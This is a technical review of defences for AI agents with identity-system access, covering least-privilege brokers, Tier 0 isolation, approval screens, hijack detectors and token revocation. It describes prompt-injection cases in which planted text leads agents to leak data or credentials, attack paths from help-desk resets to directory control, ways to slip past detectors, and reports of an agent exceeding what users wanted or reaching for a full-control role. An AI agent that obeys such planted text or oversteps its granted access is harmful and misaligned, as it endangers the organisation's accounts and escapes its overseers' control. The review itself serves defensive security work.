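Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 24.3% to 2.3% with AgenTRIM. The share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 71.1% to 77.1%, probably because the summary helped agents stop repeating the same call. Tasks took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much.

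Most of the remaining successful attacks made the agent visit a particular web page, which AgenTRIM treated as harmless reading. In a company, reading may be all an attacker needs, for example if the agent can open a table of access tokens. Betser and colleagues suggest that organisations label such tools as high-risk, but labelling every tool this way substantially reduced the number of tasks the agent completed in their tests.

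### Separating the plan from what the agent reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program containing the necessary tool calls. Another model, which has no tools, reads the emails or web pages and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter then runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may see it, and uses this record to allow or refuse each tool call.

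A help desk could use a program that takes the username from a ticket, runs the identity check and resets the account. A stranger could put any username in the ticket but could not add a step to the program. A policy could also block a reset if the username came from the ticket instead of the identity check.

CaMeL works less well when the steps depend on what the agent reads. In Progent's example, the planning model has to write its program before it sees the to-do list, so it can't know that the list includes sending a Slack message. It also has to write code to handle the results of tool calls before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers therefore had to document the format of every tool's output in advance, though it describes this as a modest job, needed only once for a given set of tools.

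Published accounts agree that CaMeL stops most attacks but disagree on how many legitimate tasks it prevents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks while agents complete a comparable number of tasks. Betser and colleagues describe the number of tasks completed as very low, though they took their figures from other papers that used different models. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks instead of replaying old ones, attacks on CaMeL and a similar system called DRIFT typically succeeded less than 5% of the time. When not under attack, agents using these two defences completed about a quarter to two-thirds of their tasks, depending on the model and the defence.

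CaMeL is also slow. In tests for *AttriGuard* (2026), it took an average of 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B, at least ten times as long as an agent with no defence. An employee may accept a three-minute wait for a new password, but such a delay would be impractical for an agent that answers hundreds of short questions an hour.

### Finding the smallest permission

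The broker MiniScope also determines which permissions an agent needs. Services such as Gmail and Slack group actions into OAuth scopes, and a user approves each scope as a whole. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers the agent's plan and prompts the user to approve any new ones.

Zhu and colleagues compared this calculation with asking language models to choose the scopes. The best models picked the smallest set of scopes 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. The calculation made tasks take only 1% to 6% longer. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

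The same method showed that some commercial products asked for more access than they needed. In December 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 functions but needed only 32, and its calendar connector requested scopes covering 12 but needed only five. The extra functions included changing and deleting emails and events, although OpenAI presented the connectors as read-only.

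MiniScope can't stop a hijacked agent from misusing a scope the user has approved. Permission to send Slack messages usually covers everyone in the company, so the agent could message the wrong person. There may also be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. For example, an agent might be able to complete a task either by reading one whole mailbox or by searching subject lines in every mailbox. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to decide which is worse. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues settle such cases by assigning weights to permissions, without discussing whether the answer is unique.

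### How far the results can be compared

| System | Attack success on AgentDojo | Legitimate tasks completed | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same | Approval for 6% of rule changes | Shi and colleagues |
| AgenTRIM | Fell from 24.3% to 2.3% | Rose from 71.1% to 77.1% | 1.85 times as long, twice the price | Betser and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Nearly all attacks failed | Accounts disagree | 105 to 165 seconds per task | *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*; *AttriGuard* |
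| MiniScope | Not measured | Not measured | 1% to 6% longer, plus confirmations | Zhu and colleagues |

The table can't show which system is best. GPT-4o without any defence was hijacked 39.9% of the time in the Progent tests and 24.3% in the AgenTRIM tests, so the tests themselves must have differed. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models are much harder to hijack, though external limits can still help them. In the Progent tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was hijacked 6.8% of the time without a defence and 0.5% of the time with Progent.

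Most of these results come from fixed attacks, which can make a weak defence look strong. This matters less when ordinary code enforces the rules. An attacker can still look for a harmful action the rules allow, or try to deceive a language model that writes the rules or approves the calls. Progent and AgenTRIM both rely on a language model in this way.

There are no published results for any of the four systems with an agent that resets passwords or changes permissions in a company's identity system. Strict limits may suit this work better than they suit AgentDojo's tasks, because a password reset always follows the same few steps, while an assistant working through someone's inbox could need almost any tool.

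### Why wrongly refused tasks lead back to broad access

Surapani and colleagues want organisations to measure how often their limits block legitimate actions. Even a low error rate adds up over a long task. If a system wrongly blocks 1% of calls and each blocked call stops the task, about 6% of six-call tasks will fail, and about 26% of 30-call tasks.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example of how access tokens encourage broad access. A developer asks a coding agent to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. The agent needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40, including 16 that can make changes, in every project the developer can open. A narrower token would work for this task, but the next task is to repair some code, which requires permission to make changes, and the one after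 that involves another project. The developer must either create a new token for each task or use one broad token for all of them.

Giving an agent a broad token saves effort immediately, and the harm appears only if somebody attacks. Nothing reminds the administrator to remove the access later, because the agent works and nobody complains. Excess access is common in other software. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed, and a security company's finding that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

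Suppose the limits on a help-desk agent wrongly refuse 2% of 10,000 resets a year. If staff spend 20 minutes on each of these 200 cases, at €40 an hour, the refusals cost about €2,700 a year. The organisation can easily afford this, but employees who can't work will complain, and the administrator can end the complaints by letting the agent reset any account. This would prevent fewer than one wrongly refused reset a day, but would put all 5,000 accounts in the earlier example at risk again.

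When a call is refused, an agent may well turn to a more powerful tool if one is available. Yang and colleagues found that agents did this after temporary errors, but they did not test refusals. Progent reduces this risk by giving the agent the reason for a blocked call, so that it can look for a permitted alternative, and by blocking any call that no rule allows.

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small set of permanent permissions and letting it borrow others for a limited time, so that temporary needs don't become standing access. Borrowing would use up a budget, and more powerful permissions would use more of it. The owner would set an outer limit in advance, and certain combinations would never be available, such as reading untrusted text, reading private data and sending information out. If the agent kept borrowing the same permission for legitimate work, the owner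 could decide whether to make it permanent. The proposal has not been tested, and a poorly chosen budget could cause wrongful refusals when an agent runs out mid-task.

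## Keeping agents away from Tier 0 systems

Broad access is most dangerous when it extends to Tier 0, which consists of the identity systems and everything that can control them. Administrators have long protected these systems with rules stricter than least privilege, and they can use the same rules to decide which permissions an agent may hold.

### The tier model and its successor

In Microsoft's original three-tier model for Active Directory, Tier 0 held the identity systems, Tier 1 held servers and business applications, and Tier 2 held employees' computers. An administrator who managed both the directory and employees' computers had a separate account for each job.

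This suited companies that ran everything on their own Windows network. Microsoft later replaced it with the enterprise access model, which also covers cloud services, outside partners and automation, and which has "planes" instead of tiers. Microsoft maps one onto the other like this:

| Older tier | Enterprise access model |
|---|---|
| Tier 0 | Control plane: the systems that decide who gets access |
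| Tier 1 | Management plane (tools for running many systems at once) and data/workload plane (the business's applications and data) |
| Tier 2 | General access pathways: the routes by which users and applications reach everything else |

Both models are meant to stop anyone from using a lower level to control a higher one. Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* says this can happen through attacks or "abuse of legitimate processes". A password reset is a legitimate process, so an attacker who obtains one by deception may not need to break into anything.

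In most companies that use Microsoft's systems, Tier 0 includes:

- domain controllers, the servers that hold Active Directory and check sign-ins
- directory synchronisation, which copies accounts between Active Directory and Entra ID
- certificate authorities, which issue digital certificates that some systems accept in place of a password
- privileged roles such as Global Administrator, and the people and applications that hold them
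- backups of any of these, because a thief can extract password data from a copy

The list grows because whatever can control a Tier 0 system is itself Tier 0. An administrator starts with the domain controllers, adds everything that can control them, and repeats this for each addition until there is nothing left to add. A server that installs updates on the domain controllers belongs to Tier 0, and so does the technician who runs it. Microsoft also includes automation scripts and the servers through which administrators connect, if these can manage or broker privileged roles.

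The other rule is that Tier 0 credentials never appear on a less trusted machine. If an administrator signs in to the directory from an infected laptop, the intruder can steal her password or take over her session, however well the company protects the domain controllers.

### Who joins Tier 0 along with an agent

An agent that can reset a directory administrator's password usually belongs to Tier 0, as does a help-desk account with the same power. The computer the agent runs on belongs there too, because whoever controls that computer can control the agent. So does the tool server, the software that carries out the agent's actions, when it holds the credential, as it usually does.

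Anyone who can change the instructions of an agent with Tier 0 access indirectly has that access too. That might be a developer who edits the agent's prompt, or a help-desk manager who edits the policy document it consults. *Why reducing AI risk starts with treating agents as identities* (Fletcher, February 2026) makes a similar point about the accounts and workstations that developers use to configure agents. Fletcher is an incident responder at CyberArk, which sells protection for privileged accounts.

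Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) shows how an attacker can reach Tier 0 through an agent. On Microsoft's platform, agents sign in with credentials held in a blueprint, a template that several agents can share. The tester took over the account of a blueprint's owner and used it to sign in as one of the agents. That agent had permission to assign roles, which the tester used to make the owner a Global Administrator. The owner here could control the whole directory, even though a company might regard them as an ordinary developer.

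The rule about credentials also applies to agents, so an administrator shouldn't run a coding agent on the computer she uses for directory work. If she pastes a directory password into the agent's chat window, the password also goes to the company that hosts the model.

### Whether an agent that reads outside text can qualify

No one can guarantee that a current model will never treat a ticket as an instruction. So if everyone who can change a Tier 0 agent's instructions belongs to Tier 0, then strictly speaking so does everyone who can send it a ticket, which could be anyone on the internet if the help desk accepts email.

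Human administrators can also fall for a well-written message, so companies separate administrative work from email. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* describes privileged access workstations, computers for administrative work that block office software and general web browsing. The Australian Signals Directorate (2022) recommends restricting privileged accounts' access to the internet, email and web services. An agent that reads tickets and resets administrators' passwords does two jobs that a careful company would not let a person do from the same account.

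The rule keeping agents away from Tier 0 systems exists to reduce risk, and people fail too, so a proven and extremely low failure rate might one day justify an exception for a model. But the Five Eyes agencies doubt that today's tests could prove such a rate, and controlling a whole directory would be valuable enough for attackers to try many times.

An agent that reads only Tier 0's own records comes closer to meeting the standard, but those records can still contain text from strangers. A log of failed sign-ins may include whatever someone typed as a username, and employees may choose the names of their own groups and devices. A program could remove this text and pass on only account numbers and error codes, but the agent would lose some useful clues.

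Removing an agent's control over administrator accounts is easier than keeping untrusted text away from the agent. If a separate reset service rejects every request that concerns an administrator, the agent can read tickets from anyone without belonging to Tier 0. The service itself belongs in Tier 0 if its credential could reset an administrator's account, but it is a small, fixed program that people can inspect.

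### One agent with three different reset rights

Suppose a firm has 5,000 staff, including 12 administrators who can each control the whole directory. Another three employees each own an application with privileged permissions in Entra ID. The firm is deciding which passwords its help-desk agent may reset, and an attacker can persuade the agent to reset any password it is allowed to reset.

| The agent may reset | Accounts | Shortest path to full control |
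|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,000 | Reset an administrator's password and sign in |
| All non-administrators | 4,988 | Reset an application owner's password, add a secret to the application, and sign in as the application |
| Non-administrators who own no privileged service principal | 4,985 | No path through applications' owners, but possibly a longer one through groups, cloud resources or other systems |

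An attacker with rights over everyone can pose as any of the 12 administrators. In Entra ID, only a Global Administrator or a Privileged Authentication Administrator can reset a Global Administrator's password. A Privileged Authentication Administrator can also replace any other means of signing in, according to SpecterOps, a company that studies attacks on identity systems. Two-factor authentication therefore doesn't stop an attacker who holds that role.

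The closest built-in role for rights over non-administrators is Helpdesk Administrator. According to Microsoft's documentation, it can reset the passwords of people who have no administrator role or only certain minor ones, such as a role for reading the directory. It can't reset the password of a Global Administrator or of anyone who belongs to or owns a role-assignable group, which is a group that can give its members an administrator role.

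The role doesn't make the same exception for people who own applications. Microsoft warns that someone with the role may be able to assume an application owner's identity, and then the identity of a privileged application. That application might have permission to make the attacker's account a Global Administrator. Two-factor authentication on the owner's account would stop this attack at sign-in, unless the agent can also register a new phone.

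Excluding the three owners closes that path. The firm could do this by limiting the agent's role to an administrative unit, which is a defined set of accounts. Adding accounts to the unit after checking them would be safer than starting with everybody and removing the dangerous ones, because an employee may later become the owner of an application.

Some paths to Tier 0 may remain even then. Microsoft's warning also covers people who own Azure subscriptions (accounts for cloud resources), people who own groups, and administrators of other systems such as email. Suppose an employee owns a group whose members can edit the scripts on the directory synchronisation server. The attacker could have the agent reset that employee's password, sign in as the employee, add an account to the group, and use that account to change a script. This would give the attacker access to Tier 0 without resetting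 an administrator's password. Each firm has to check for such paths because they depend on how its own systems are set up.

Removing the agent's rights over 15 accounts costs little. If resets are spread evenly over the staff and the agent would otherwise handle 10,000 a year, people have to handle 30 of them. At 20 minutes each and €40 an hour, this costs €400 a year.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the right to reset a password in Entra ID includes the right to change the phone numbers and alternative email addresses used for self-service resets. If the identity check sends a code to the employee's phone, an agent with this right could change the number first. The firm should therefore give the right to the reset service, which can refuse to change contact details, and give the agent only the short-lived token for each reset.

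### How far built-in protections help

Active Directory has an old defence against the most direct of these attacks. Microsoft's *AdminSDHolder, Protected Groups and Security Descriptor Propagator* describes a help-desk worker who is allowed to reset passwords in one organisational unit, a folder of accounts. If a domain administrator's account is in that folder, the worker could reset its password and take control of the domain.

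Active Directory prevents this by keeping a template of permissions, called AdminSDHolder, for its most privileged accounts and groups. These accounts don't inherit permissions from the folder they are in, so the worker's right to reset passwords there doesn't apply to them. Every 60 minutes by default, the system compares their permissions with the template and reverses any changes. The same defence would work against an AI agent with the worker's permissions.

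AdminSDHolder doesn't protect everything in Tier 0. In *AdminSDHolder*, Sykora (2025) points out that it protects only accounts in its own domain and deliberately leaves out members of the Domain Controllers group. Some accounts outside the protected groups can also control the directory. For example, an agent might still be able to reset the password of an account that runs the domain controllers' backup software. Anyone who can edit the AdminSDHolder template can also weaken the protection for every account that depends on it.

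One Microsoft page attributes the hourly repair to a process called SDProp, but Microsoft's directory team wrote that SDProp has nothing in particular to do with protected accounts, and Sykora agrees. The page's mistake doesn't change what the protection does, but it could mislead an administrator trying to work out why the protection failed.

Entra ID bars agent identities from being Global Administrators or User Administrators, holding custom roles, or joining role-assignable groups. The roles it permits for agents include none of the usual password-reset roles. A company that wants its agent to reset passwords directly may therefore run it under an ordinary service principal, which these limits don't cover. To reset passwords, the service principal needs an administrator role as well as the relevant permission, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in CoreView's *Granting roles for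 Graph application*.

The limits also have gaps. Compass Security tried to give an agent identity 1,041 different permissions, and Entra ID blocked only 97. Many of the rest are probably harmless, but Compass considered six dangerous or relevant to Tier 0. For example, Entra ID blocked a permission to manage all applications but allowed one to update them, which is enough to add new credentials. Compass also found no limits on the roles an agent could hold over Azure resources. An administrator still had to grant these permissions, so the results show what a careless administrator could allow, not what agents normally have. Microsoft says its lists will change, and it may have closed some of these gaps since the tests in spring 2026.

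### Isolation in practice

For people, isolation means an ordinary account for email and an administrative account that works only from a privileged workstation. Microsoft also asks companies to decide in advance what will happen when an attacker takes over an administrator's account, device or session. Companies should decide the same for any agent that works at this level.

A company that wants agents in more than one tier needs separate agents, with different credentials, computers and tool servers. This separation achieves little if the agent that reads tickets can send free text to the Tier 0 agent, because the text could contain an attacker's instructions. The ticket agent should instead fill in a form with fixed fields, such as account number and request type, and a program should check the form before the Tier 0 agent receives it.

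Read-only access is much safer than permission to make changes, but it can still expose secrets. Microsoft allows agents to hold the Global Reader role, which doesn't let them change settings. According to Microsoft's permissions reference, however, the role does let them read BitLocker keys, which someone with a stolen company laptop could use to unlock its encrypted disk. An agent that is used just to check sign-in policies should have permission to read only those policies.

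The agent can also propose a change for a person to make. For example, it might notice that a policy doesn't require two-factor authentication for new staff and write a correction, which an administrator enters from her own workstation. The agent never has permission to change the policy, so a hijacked agent can only offer bad advice. If the administrator instead clicks "approve" and the agent makes the change, a Tier 0 credential is still within the agent's reach.

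Bad advice can do damage too. An attacker might have the agent propose a rule with a small exception that lets the attacker in, and a busy administrator might copy the rule without noticing the exception.

### One directory or two

Companies also have to decide where to keep agents' identities. Among the organisations in the Semperis survey that track AI identities, 57% use the same system for agents and people, and 43% use separate systems. Sarah Cecchetti, a product director at Semperis, sees "serious drawbacks to both approaches".

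A shared directory lets a company apply the roles and rules it already has. Microsoft says one policy in Entra ID can block all agent identities, allow only listed ones, or block those that seem risky. But Cecchetti notes that some agents last only 30 seconds and do jobs that no existing role covers. They can increase a directory to hundreds of times its size and end up with more access than they need.

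Agents can also be hard to pick out in a shared directory. Microsoft's audit logs list an agent identity's actions under a service principal and the actions of an agent's user account under a user, so an investigator has to look up each identity to learn whether it belongs to an agent. Compass found that permissions an agent inherits from its blueprint don't appear in the agent's own record, so an administrator who checks only that record will underestimate its access.

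A flaw in the shared system can let someone use access to agents to reach everything else, as happened with the Agent ID Administrator role. Some separation is still possible within one directory. In Compass's tests, two existing roles for managing ordinary applications gave no control over agents.

If agents' accounts are kept in a separate directory, an attacker who takes over that directory doesn't automatically control employees' accounts. But a second directory costs more to run, and a company that closes an agent's account in one may forget to remove its access in the other. The link between the directories is also a weak point. A help-desk agent still has to change employees' accounts, so the main directory must accept requests from the agent's directory or from a reset service. If that link can be used to reset any account's password, both the link and the separate directory belong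 to Tier 0.

For a help-desk agent, then, the limits on the link matter more than the number of directories. A separate directory makes more sense for thousands of short-lived agents that never need to change an employee's account. Administrators' accounts could also be separated. A 2024 conference presentation published by Semperis compared isolation inside one tenant with a separate "Red Tenant".

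### Evidence that isolation works

The most systematic evidence comes from attack-path analysis, in which an analyst draws the directory as a graph. Each user, computer or group is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means the first can gain control of the second. Software then searches for routes from an ordinary account to Tier 0. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) traces the idea to Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, who in 2009 described an "identity snowball attack" in which each stolen identity helps the intruder reach the next.

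In the example firm, an agent with reset rights over everyone has an arrow to each of the 12 administrators. Limiting those rights to non-administrators removes the 12 arrows but leaves three to the application owners, each of whom has an arrow to an application that has an arrow to the directory. Removing the three arrows is certain to break those routes if the graph is accurate.

However, a graph may omit a password in a script or a flaw that nobody has found. A standard analysis may also miss the arrow from whoever writes a ticket to the agent that reads it, because no permission in the directory represents that link. The analyst has to add it by hand. The analysis also can't give the likelihood of an attack, because attackers may never try a path that appears on the graph.

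In real incidents, intruders do use other people's accounts. According to Fletcher's article, 63% of observed incidents involved identity-based attacks. Cases like the one at Marks and Spencer support protecting the reset process, but they don't show how many attacks isolation has stopped, since a company may never learn that isolation blocked an intruder.

No controlled trial seems to have tested whether isolating Tier 0 reduces the damage from compromised agents. A company could partly find out by hiring testers to attack two copies of its directory, one with isolation and one without, starting each time with control of the help-desk agent. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the case for isolation depends mainly on strong reasoning about attack paths and on long experience with human administrators.

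### What isolation costs, and what agents could add to Tier 0's defence

Isolation takes money and time. If each of the 12 administrators needs a second computer at €2,000 and loses ten minutes a day switching accounts, the first year costs about €42,000, assuming 220 working days and €40 an hour. If a takeover of the identity system would cost €100 million, as in the earlier example, isolation pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of a takeover by about 0.04 percentage points. Having fewer administrators would also reduce the cost. Microsoft recommends fewer than ten privileged role assignments, and 12 administrators with one role each already exceed that.

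Keeping agents out of Tier 0 entirely also weakens security, because people are not very good at some of the work. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested an agent that suggests improvements to sign-in policies in Entra ID. They randomly assigned 162 identity administrators to work with or without its suggestions. The administrators who had the agent scored 48% higher overall and needed 43% less time to reach the same accuracy.

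Administrators improved most at finding recommended security policies that the organisation lacked. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.15 without the agent and 0.46 with it. This task matters for protecting Tier 0, and administrators did very badly at it without the agent, though they evidently still made many mistakes with its help.

Bono and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells the agent. They recruited freelancers, used a simulated small organisation, and did not measure whether people came to rely on the agent too much. The results show that the agent can be useful, but they leave open whether it is safe, because nobody attacked it during the trial. Still, the participants had only read access to the directory and the agent only made suggestions, so the benefit didn't depend on giving the agent permission to change anything.

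An agent's suggestions are less useful overnight, when no administrator is awake to carry them out. As a compromise, a firm could let the agent act under a limit that Microsoft places on some human security staff, who can act only on non-administrators' accounts. Entra Diff's *Privileged Roles Permissions* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, recorded in September that the Security Administrator role had joined two other security roles that are restricted in this way. With that limit, the agent could suspend any of the 4,988 ordinary accounts overnight but would wake a person if one of the 12 administrators' accounts showed unusual activity.

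That delay gives an intruder with an administrator's account more time. But if the agent could also suspend administrators, an attacker who hijacked it could lock out all 12 people who could stop the attack. A company that needs a faster response could let the agent suspend one administrator at a time, with that limit enforced outside the agent, and keep an emergency administrator account that the agent can't modify.

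## Approval, detection and recovery when an agent is compromised

Even an agent with narrow permissions can do harm, for example by suspending the wrong accounts or resetting a password for an impostor who has passed the identity check. A company therefore needs people who can refuse dangerous actions, ways to detect those that go ahead, and a plan for undoing them.

### Actions that need a person's consent

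If a person had to approve everything an agent did, the agent would save little work. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends asking for approval when a mistake would do serious harm, such as when the agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records. It also wants a person to review any request to delete logs. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because a hijacked agent could classify the attacker's actions as routine.

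A help-desk agent could reset an ordinary employee's password without approval once the identity check succeeds. It should need approval to register a new phone, add someone to a powerful group or relax the rules on who may sign in, because each could give a stranger lasting access.

Two people should approve any change that could lead to control of the directory, since one person may be careless, deceived or dishonest. They should decide separately, because someone who sees that a colleague has already approved may not look closely.

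A phone call helps when it's unclear who is making a request. Suppose Dana from payroll has lost her phone, so the identity check can't send her a code. The help desk can call her manager on a number from the personnel records and ask them to confirm the request with Dana in person. A number in the ticket is no use, because the person who wrote the ticket chose it. The help desk should also distrust a number changed in the records that morning.

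### What the approver has to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a dangerous request that looks harmless. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then ask for permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and nothing in the request shows what the file contains.

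Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups and gave each group a different approval screen. Each volunteer judged six harmless requests and six harmful ones.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
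| The exact call, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The benefit of organising it better is less certain, because the estimated effect ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. The volunteers were also unpaid and had nothing of their own at risk.

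Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. If two people had to approve each request and decided independently, they would let through only about 6% of the harmful requests, but also only 74% of the harmless ones. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because a screen that misleads one person may mislead the other.

The details shown to the person approving an action should come from the software that records or carries out the tool call rather than the agent, because a hijacked agent might describe creating a new administrator as "fixing Dana's login". Hossain and colleagues' design takes these details from a separate recorder and checks the action again if it changes after approval.

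An agent's explanation of its actions can also mislead an automated reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that reviews the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The reviewer did worse when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, so Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the tool calls.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

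Users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but this figure alone doesn't show whether they read the prompts first. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 93%. Measuring carelessness requires knowing which requests users should have refused and whether they did.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence. By August the approval rate was 97%, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. They evidently do object to some requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

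Anthropic also reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall, since people who click quickly also get through more prompts.

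The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was also making the case for auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands.

In earlier tests, the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. It usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and changes to an identity system deserve at least as much care. The automated reviewer can still be a useful extra check. At Anthropic, it stopped Claude from using a role with full control of a cloud account when the task was to set up read-only access to billing data.

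Too many prompts also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, users had allowed every action without a prompt, and in 31, the prompts contained too little information for users to make an informed choice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, so a vendor shouldn't treat them as a sign of growing trust.

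A company can reduce fatigue by asking for approval less often. If 2% of the 10,000 resets in the earlier example need approval, staff see about 200 requests a year, or roughly one each working day.

### Why a hijacked agent looks normal in the logs

An intruder using an employee's account may attract attention by signing in from another country at three in the morning. A hijacked agent works from its usual server with its own credentials, and may well run all night anyway. Valenzuela notes in *The Agent Identity Problem* that checks on the user, device, source and resource can therefore all succeed. In his example, an agent summarises a contract containing hidden instructions to send out credentials, and the user gets a normal summary while the security team gets no alert.

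Attacks on the directory itself can be just as hard to spot. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024) covers 17 common techniques. The Stack reports that many of them use the directory's legitimate functions.

A hijacked agent is easier to detect if it has its own identity and the logs record who asked for each action and in which ticket, because a program can then compare what the agent did with what people requested. For example, the program could raise an alarm whenever a password reset doesn't follow a successful identity check for the same account. This rule works even if nobody knows the agent's normal behaviour.

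An agent must not be able to alter the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to them, since an attacker could otherwise use the agent to delete the evidence.

Rate limits contain an attack and can also reveal it. The agent in the example handles about 45 resets on a working day, so a limit of 20 an hour would rarely delay anyone. An attacker who wanted a thousand accounts would soon reach the limit, which should trigger an alert, but the limit would not reveal an attacker who wanted only one.

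Decoys can catch a quieter attacker. A company might create a fake administrator account or leave a fake password in a file, and raise an alarm if anyone tries to use it, since a real employee or agent has no reason to. Valenzuela finds decoy credentials the most valuable of his three layers of defence in practice, particularly when filters and permission checks have failed.

### How well detectors perform

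In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) tested decoys on simulated agents. They added three fake tools, with names such as "exfiltrate data to attacker server", and five fake credentials. They also listed the values that real tools could accept, such as the bank accounts an agent could send money to.

AgentShield detected 117 of the 129 attacks (90.7%) that GPT-4o-mini followed and all 125 that GPT-5-mini followed. It raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs with GPT-4o-mini, which is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.8%.

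These results are weaker evidence for decoys than they seem, because the lists of permitted values raised more alarms than the false tools on both models. The false credentials caught nothing in the standard tests because agents never opened the files containing them, but they did catch attacks designed to steal credentials. The paper reports elsewhere that no attack succeeded against GPT-5-mini, so the 125 cases must reflect a looser definition of success.

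Rassul and Rashid also tried attacks written to avoid the traps. AgentShield caught all 43 that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, but missed seven of the 41 that succeeded against two open models.

Other detectors are trained to recognise suspicious patterns in an agent's tool calls. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) shows why a good test score can mislead when attacks are rare. One detector in the paper scored a hijacked session higher than a harmless one about 88% of the time. With a fixed alarm threshold, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless ones.

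Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 sessions are hijacked. This detector would catch about 15 of them but also flag about 188 of the 980 harmless sessions, or roughly 12 false alarms for each real one. If only one session in 1,000 were hijacked, the ratio would be about 250 to one. An analyst who has to read every alert could become as tired as the person approving prompts.

The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one collection of simulated sessions did no better than chance on another. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the share of attacks that one detector caught from 77% to 3%, though the researchers did not check whether the longer attacks would still work on the agent.

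Another monitor in the tests uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request, and it worked on both collections without special training. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, the monitor running on an open model would produce about nine false alarms for each real one, even on the collection where it did better. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it would produce about two on that collection but more than 17 on the other.

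Detectors with this many false alarms can help an analyst choose which sessions to read, but they shouldn't lock accounts automatically. An alarm for a reset without an identity check, or for using a decoy, is a better reason to stop an agent immediately.

### Stopping the agent and revoking its tokens

After a serious alarm, the company should first disable the agent's account. Closing the program isn't enough, because the attacker may have copied its credentials. Staff should also stop any sub-agents and scheduled tasks that the agent started, and save its logs and memory for the investigation. If the attack came from a malicious ticket and that ticket is still in the queue when they restart the agent, the same attack may work again.

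Staff then need to revoke the agent's access tokens and any refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens. Revocation may not take effect immediately, because many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the identity system has revoked it.

Suppose it takes 20 minutes to detect an attack and disable the agent. Just before the agent is disabled, the attacker gets a token that services will accept for another 60 minutes. The attacker has 80 minutes in total, which is enough for 2,400 actions at one every two seconds.

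| Time to detect and disable | Token lifetime | Total exposure | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 80 minutes | 2,400 |
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 750 |
| 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 65 minutes | 1,950 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 300 |

A five-minute token reduces the number of actions an attacker can take by 69%, and most of the remaining exposure comes from slow detection. But short-lived tokens don't help much until the company notices the attack, because an agent that is still running keeps getting new ones. According to Meta's dates, the Instagram attacks went on for about 45 days before Meta noticed.

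A limit of 20 resets an hour would reduce the 2,400 actions to about 27 resets, even with the longer token. Neither this limit nor a shorter token lifetime helps if the attacker needs only one action. For example, an attacker who can create an administrator account in the first two seconds can keep using it after all the agent's tokens have expired.

### Replacing keys and finding what the attacker added

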